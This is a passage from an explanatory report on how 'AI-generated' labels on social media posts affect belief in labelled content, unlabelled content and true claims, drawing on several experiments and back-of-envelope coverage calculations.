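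The Talarico video shows how someone can technically disclose AI use without doing much to inform viewers, since its "AI Generated" label was in tiny letters. A full-screen warning before the video, like those in the deepfake experiments, would be hard to miss. But if platforms put one on every AI post, people would probably learn to tap past it within days, so platforms have good reason to keep such warnings for a small number of dangerous fakes.

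### From the survey to a real feed

None of these experiments measured how many people notice an AI label while scrolling through their own feed. The closest evidence is indirect. Ofcom found that only about a third of UK adults had ever seen an AI label, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found some labels only in post descriptions.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a label affects only the people who notice it, then:

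effect in a feed ≈ effect in the experiment × (share who notice in the feed / share who noticed in the experiment)

If 80% of participants noticed the plain AI label in October 2023 and 40% of people would notice it in a feed (both numbers are invented), the reduction in belief would halve, from 0.14 to 0.07 standard deviations. This assumes that people who notice the label in a feed react as strongly as survey participants, which may be too optimistic, since they haven't just agreed to answer questions about it.

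The video experiments required even more attention. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen for at least five seconds, and Clark and Lewandowsky excluded people who couldn't answer a question about what the video had said. Excluding inattentive viewers makes sense when testing whether a warning works on people who have watched the whole video. On TikTok, many viewers leave before the end and may miss both the label and the false claim.

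Most of the experiments tested a label once, on one post, and asked viewers about it minutes later. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the effect on belief survived a short distracting task. Nobody knows whether it would last a week, or whether people would remember the claim and forget the label. Repetition could also weaken labels. Someone who has seen "AI-generated" on fifty harmless cat videos may not stop to think when it appears on a post showing an explosion.

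Stated intentions to share are also weak evidence. People may say they wouldn't share a fake because that is the respectable answer, then share it because it made them laugh, which would make labels look more effective than they are. Despite this bias, the plain AI label had almost no effect on stated intentions, so its real effect on the sharing of striking fakes is probably small.

The age of the material could skew the results in either direction. The images circulated in 2023, when generators still made obvious mistakes, and the John Carter deepfake was a face swap from 2022. In the 2022 experiment, 32 of the 52 people who recognised the video as fake cited something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, while only 22 mentioned the warning. Tests of crisis videos by Liang and colleagues showed that viewers can no longer rely on such defects.

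When a fake is flawless, the label may be a viewer's only clue. Labels could therefore influence viewers more than they did in 2022, particularly if people follow them as readily as participants did in the face experiment. But viewers can also dismiss a label as a mistake more easily when they see nothing in the video to support it, and those who have seen platforms mislabel real photographs would have some reason to do so.

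## What do labels do to true content and to content without a label?

An "AI-generated" label makes people somewhat less likely to believe a misleading AI image. In several experiments, people who had seen labels on some images trusted unlabeled images slightly more. Labels also made people doubt true claims.

The worry about unlabelled content comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues reported in *The Implied Truth Effect* that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without a warning. Readers may have assumed that someone had checked those headlines and found nothing wrong. In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asked whether AI labels would have an "implied un-manipulated effect", an early name for the implied authenticity effect.

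### Twelve Instagram posts

*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) tested this with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve mock Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six had real news photographs, such as one of Donald Trump in a safety vest. The other six had images generated or altered by AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

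About a third of the participants saw no labels. Another third saw "AI-generated" on three of the six AI images, chosen at random for each person, and the rest saw "Misleading" on three of them. No real photograph carried a label.

Each of the two labels lowered the rating of the image that carried it by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. The Tyson picture, for example, averaged 0.39 without a label and 0.25 with one.

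People who had seen a label also rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher, or 0.057 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). This was about a fifth of the direct effect. In the 2020 research on headlines, the gain for unlabelled items was about a third of the warning's effect.

The gain for unlabelled images held for real photographs but not clearly for AI images:

| Images | Change in rating | In standard deviations | Distinguishable from zero? |
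|---|---|---|---|
| **AI images with a label** | −0.09 | −0.27 | Yes |
| **All images without a label** | +0.019 | +0.057 | Yes |
| **Real photographs** | +0.024 | about +0.07 | Yes |
| **AI images without a label** | +0.011 | about +0.03 | No |

The difference between the last two rows could also be due to chance, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the question. The experiment therefore neither establishes nor rules out that labels make unlabelled fakes more believable.

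Greater belief in a real photograph is usually good. Without labels, the six real photographs had an average rating of only 0.63, although every event they showed had happened. If the separate estimates are right, labels helped people tell real events from invented ones. Ratings of real photographs rose by 0.024 and ratings of AI images fell by about 0.04 on average, so the gap between them grew from about 0.35 to 0.42.

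The experiment didn't include real photographs with false captions, where extra trust would do harm. Its participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and very confident in their internet skills. Only four were 65 or older, and older participants tended to rate images as more authentic, so the sample had very few of the people who may be easiest to fool.

Other experiments on images had mixed results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) describes a follow-up experiment on unlabelled AI images that found almost no overall change. The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects. Labels on earlier images implied that later images without one were authentic,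 but they also made people more sceptical in general.

### How much does a platform have to label?

If labels reduce belief in the AI images that carry them and raise belief in the AI images that don't, a platform that labels very few could make people more credulous on average. The German results allow a rough estimate of the point at which labels start to help. Let *c* be the share of AI images with a label. Suppose labelled images lose 0.27 standard deviations of belief and unlabelled ones gain a fifth of that, 0.054:

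average change in belief = 0.054(1 − c) − 0.27c

If a platform labels a share c of AI images, the gains and losses cancel when 0.27c = 0.054(1 − c), which gives c = 0.054/0.324, or about 17%. Labels would lower average belief in AI images only if the platform labelled more than that share.

Most of the coverage rates that auditors have measured are well above that:

| Test | Coverage | Estimated average change in belief |
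|---|---|---|
| **Instagram, uploads in March 2026** | 14% | +0.01 |
| **Five platforms, uploads in October 2025** | 33% | −0.05 |
| **Four platforms, deepfakes in real posts, August 2026** | 33% | −0.05 |
| **Four platforms, uploads in September 2026** | 61% | −0.14 |

On these figures, only Instagram's labelling in March 2026 would have done more harm than good, and only slightly. But the calculation assumes that the spillover is the same size whatever share of AI images is labelled, and Pawelczyk and colleagues measured it only when half of them were.

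The spillover should change with coverage, because a missing label is better evidence that an image is real when more AI images are labelled. Suppose one image in five is AI-made and real photographs never get a label. If a platform labels 10% of the AI images, an unlabelled image still has an 18% chance of being AI-made, so a viewer who knew this would hardly trust it more. The chance falls to 11% if the platform labels half of the AI images, and to about 2% if it labels 90%. For well-informed viewers, the spillover should therefore be tiny at low coverage, and labels should start to help well before one image in six has one.

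But viewers don't know what share of AI content is labeled. Someone who has heard that platforms must label AI content may assume that nearly all of it carries a label. For them, the spillover could be as large at 14% coverage as at 50%, or larger.

The one-in-six figure is also imprecise. It applies the average gain for all unlabelled images to AI images. With the smaller estimate for AI images alone, the break-even point drops to about 11%. With the overall estimate, the break-even point could be from 5% to 27% across the confidence interval, and this range doesn't include uncertainty in the direct effect.

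Labels that viewers overlook would move the figure in the opposite direction. If people noticed only half the labels on a platform with 33% coverage, they would treat about 83% of its AI images as unlabelled. The platform would then be at the break-even point, provided viewers had noticed enough labels to expect one on every AI image.

A bigger problem is that the calculation counts every AI image equally. People who want to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label, so the unlabelled images probably include more than their share of the dangerous ones. A small rise in belief in a fake missile strike could easily outweigh a larger drop in belief in a fake picture of a celebrity's holiday. The calculation shows that low coverage can backfire, but 17% would be a bad target for a platform.

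### Labels on true claims

The 2025 attack on Evin Prison was real, but the clip of it that Israel's foreign minister shared was probably AI-generated. An accurate AI label on that clip might have led some viewers to conclude that the attack never happened.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, measured this kind of penalty on news headlines. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half the headlines were true. People had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the articles' text. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how willing they were to share them.

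Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points, whether or not AI had written it. A "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points, so people didn't treat the two labels as equivalent. Because the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines alike, it didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones.

The penalty had little to do with the quality of the writing. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

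A second experiment by Altay and Gilardi helps explain the penalty. They told some participants that "AI-generated" meant AI had only improved an article's style and clarity, and told others that AI had written a first draft. The label did not cause scepticism in either group, but it did among participants who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and among those given no explanation. People apparently assume the most extensive use of AI unless told otherwise. This is a good argument for separate "AI generated" and "AI modified" notices, like the EU's icons, though the experiment tested explanations of a label on text rather than icons on pictures.

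The evidence on images is less consistent. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labels on AI images made people less likely to believe and share political news posts, even when the claims were true. Sanderson and colleagues found that labels, even incorrect ones, changed people's beliefs about a political image's origin but not about whether the image was true.

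The penalty may also depend on what other content people think they are seeing. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reviews an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A label might therefore matter much less on a platform where most posts were AI-made.

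Keeping quiet about AI use avoids the penalty, but people may trust the source less if they find out later. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested AI-generated public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing AI use at the start made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. When people found out only afterwards, they retained more but trusted the source much less. A health agency that expects to need the public's trust again should probably accept the smaller loss and disclose at the start.

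#### Can a label make a false post more credible?

In a study published in the *Journal of Science Communication* in March 2026, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight health posts in the style of the social network Weibo, four accurate and four false. GPT-4 wrote all eight. A random selection of the posts carried a red notice saying that a system had detected the content as AI-generated.

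The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones, so readers became worse at telling the two apart.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers took the notice as a sign of objectivity because many people expect machines to be more objective than humans. They call this a "heuristic trust trap", according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. They propose adding a warning that nobody has independently confirmed the information.

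That explanation fits the false posts better than the accurate ones, because an air of objectivity should have raised the ratings of accurate posts too. A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had used a pilot test to choose accurate posts that people found credible and false posts that they didn't, so less certain readers would have moved their ratings towards the middle of the scale, down for accurate posts and up for false ones. Altay and Gilardi found no such rise for false headlines, so this result needs repeating before anyone bases a policy on it.

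### Treating the label as a verdict

Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed Americans and Europeans to find out how people use labels. Labels might prompt people to think harder about whether every post was true. Less hopefully, people might use them as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true.

Participants judged news posts that each paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image, in equal numbers. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were sometimes missing or wrong.

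The results were consistent with people using this shortcut. Labels lowered belief in claims with AI images, whether the claims were true or false, and raised belief in false claims with human-made images. People followed the labels even when they were wrong, so they were also more likely to believe a false claim if its AI image was unlabelled.

The most worrying of these effects is that labelling AI images increased belief in false claims with human-made images. Real photographs with misleading captions or deceptive crops are still a common form of misinformation, and they would stay unlabelled even if platforms labelled all AI content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people assumed the platform had labelled everything false, or that looking out for AI distracted them from older forms of deception. Altay and Gilardi found no comparable effect for headlines, so it may be specific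 to images.

The penalty on true claims with AI images probably affects fewer posts at present, since most news agencies don't illustrate stories with realistic AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true posts with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. Real feeds also don't contain equal numbers of all four combinations, so the survey can't show how often each mistake would happen on Instagram.

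### Real footage dismissed as fake

As people learn how convincing AI videos can be, someone caught on camera can more plausibly claim that the footage is fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. *Unspectacular Feed* describes how dramatic AI images of wars and disasters may also make real footage seem unconvincing, by raising people's expectations of what suffering looks like.

Labels could make the problem worse by constantly reminding people that fakes exist. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier research in which telling people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones. The added scepticism that Sanderson and colleagues found is consistent with this.

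A wrong label on real footage does more direct damage, because a politician can cite the label and viewers have little basis for rejecting it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups before their survey, and one group worried that labels on historic photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust.

Correct labels don't guarantee that people will trust the labelling. In the survey group that saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed AI images without a label and 49% thought some human-made images had wrongly received one, though neither had happened. The researchers acknowledge that the questions may have prompted these answers, but the results suggest that people readily believe a labelling system has made a mistake.

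The implied authenticity effect might make unlabelled fakes more believable, but it also works against the liar's dividend by making people more willing to believe real pictures without a label. In the German experiment, people who had seen labels on AI images were slightly more willing to believe real news photographs.

How much help a missing label should give depends on coverage. If real footage never gets a label, the absence of one multiplies the odds that a video is real by:

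1 / (1 − c)

If platforms label 33% of AI videos, the absence of a label multiplies the odds that a video is real by only 1.5, so a politician can plausibly say that an unlabeled video is a fake the platform missed. At 61% coverage the factor is about 2.6, and at 95% it would be 20. These figures apply to a typical AI video and are too high for one whose maker took care to avoid a label.

None of these experiments tested a politician's denial of a real video, so the overall effect of labels on such denials is unknown. The most plausible guess is that patchy and error-prone labels help liars, while accurate, widely applied labels weaken their denials.

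### Can platforms offset the side effects?

The spillover from labels to unlabelled content is small. Belief in that content rises by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, much less than belief falls for an image that carries a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that even a small increase could matter when it applies to every unlabelled fake that millions of people see. They are right about the scale, but the benefits of labels add up in the same way. The better reason for caution is that the unlabelled fakes may be more harmful than the labelled ones.

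Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend labelling as much AI content as possible. Higher coverage leaves fewer fakes to benefit from the spillover, but it would also give viewers better reason to trust unlabelled content, so any fake left unlabelled could be unusually persuasive.

Explaining the labelling system to viewers may not solve this. Altay and Gilardi's definitions removed the penalty on labelled headlines, but according to the review in the face study, the implied truth effect persisted even after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants.

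Platforms could also mark authentic content. In the 2020 research on headlines, adding a "Verified" label to some true headlines removed the implied truth effect, presumably because unlabeled headlines no longer looked as if they had passed a check. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a label such as "Human-made" for images, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice as a promising example.

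The comparison with "Verified" is imperfect, though, because that label meant a headline was true. A camera notice could correctly appear on old footage that someone posts as today's news, and make the false claim more convincing. Camera notices could also cast doubt on real footage from witnesses whose phones don't add credentials.
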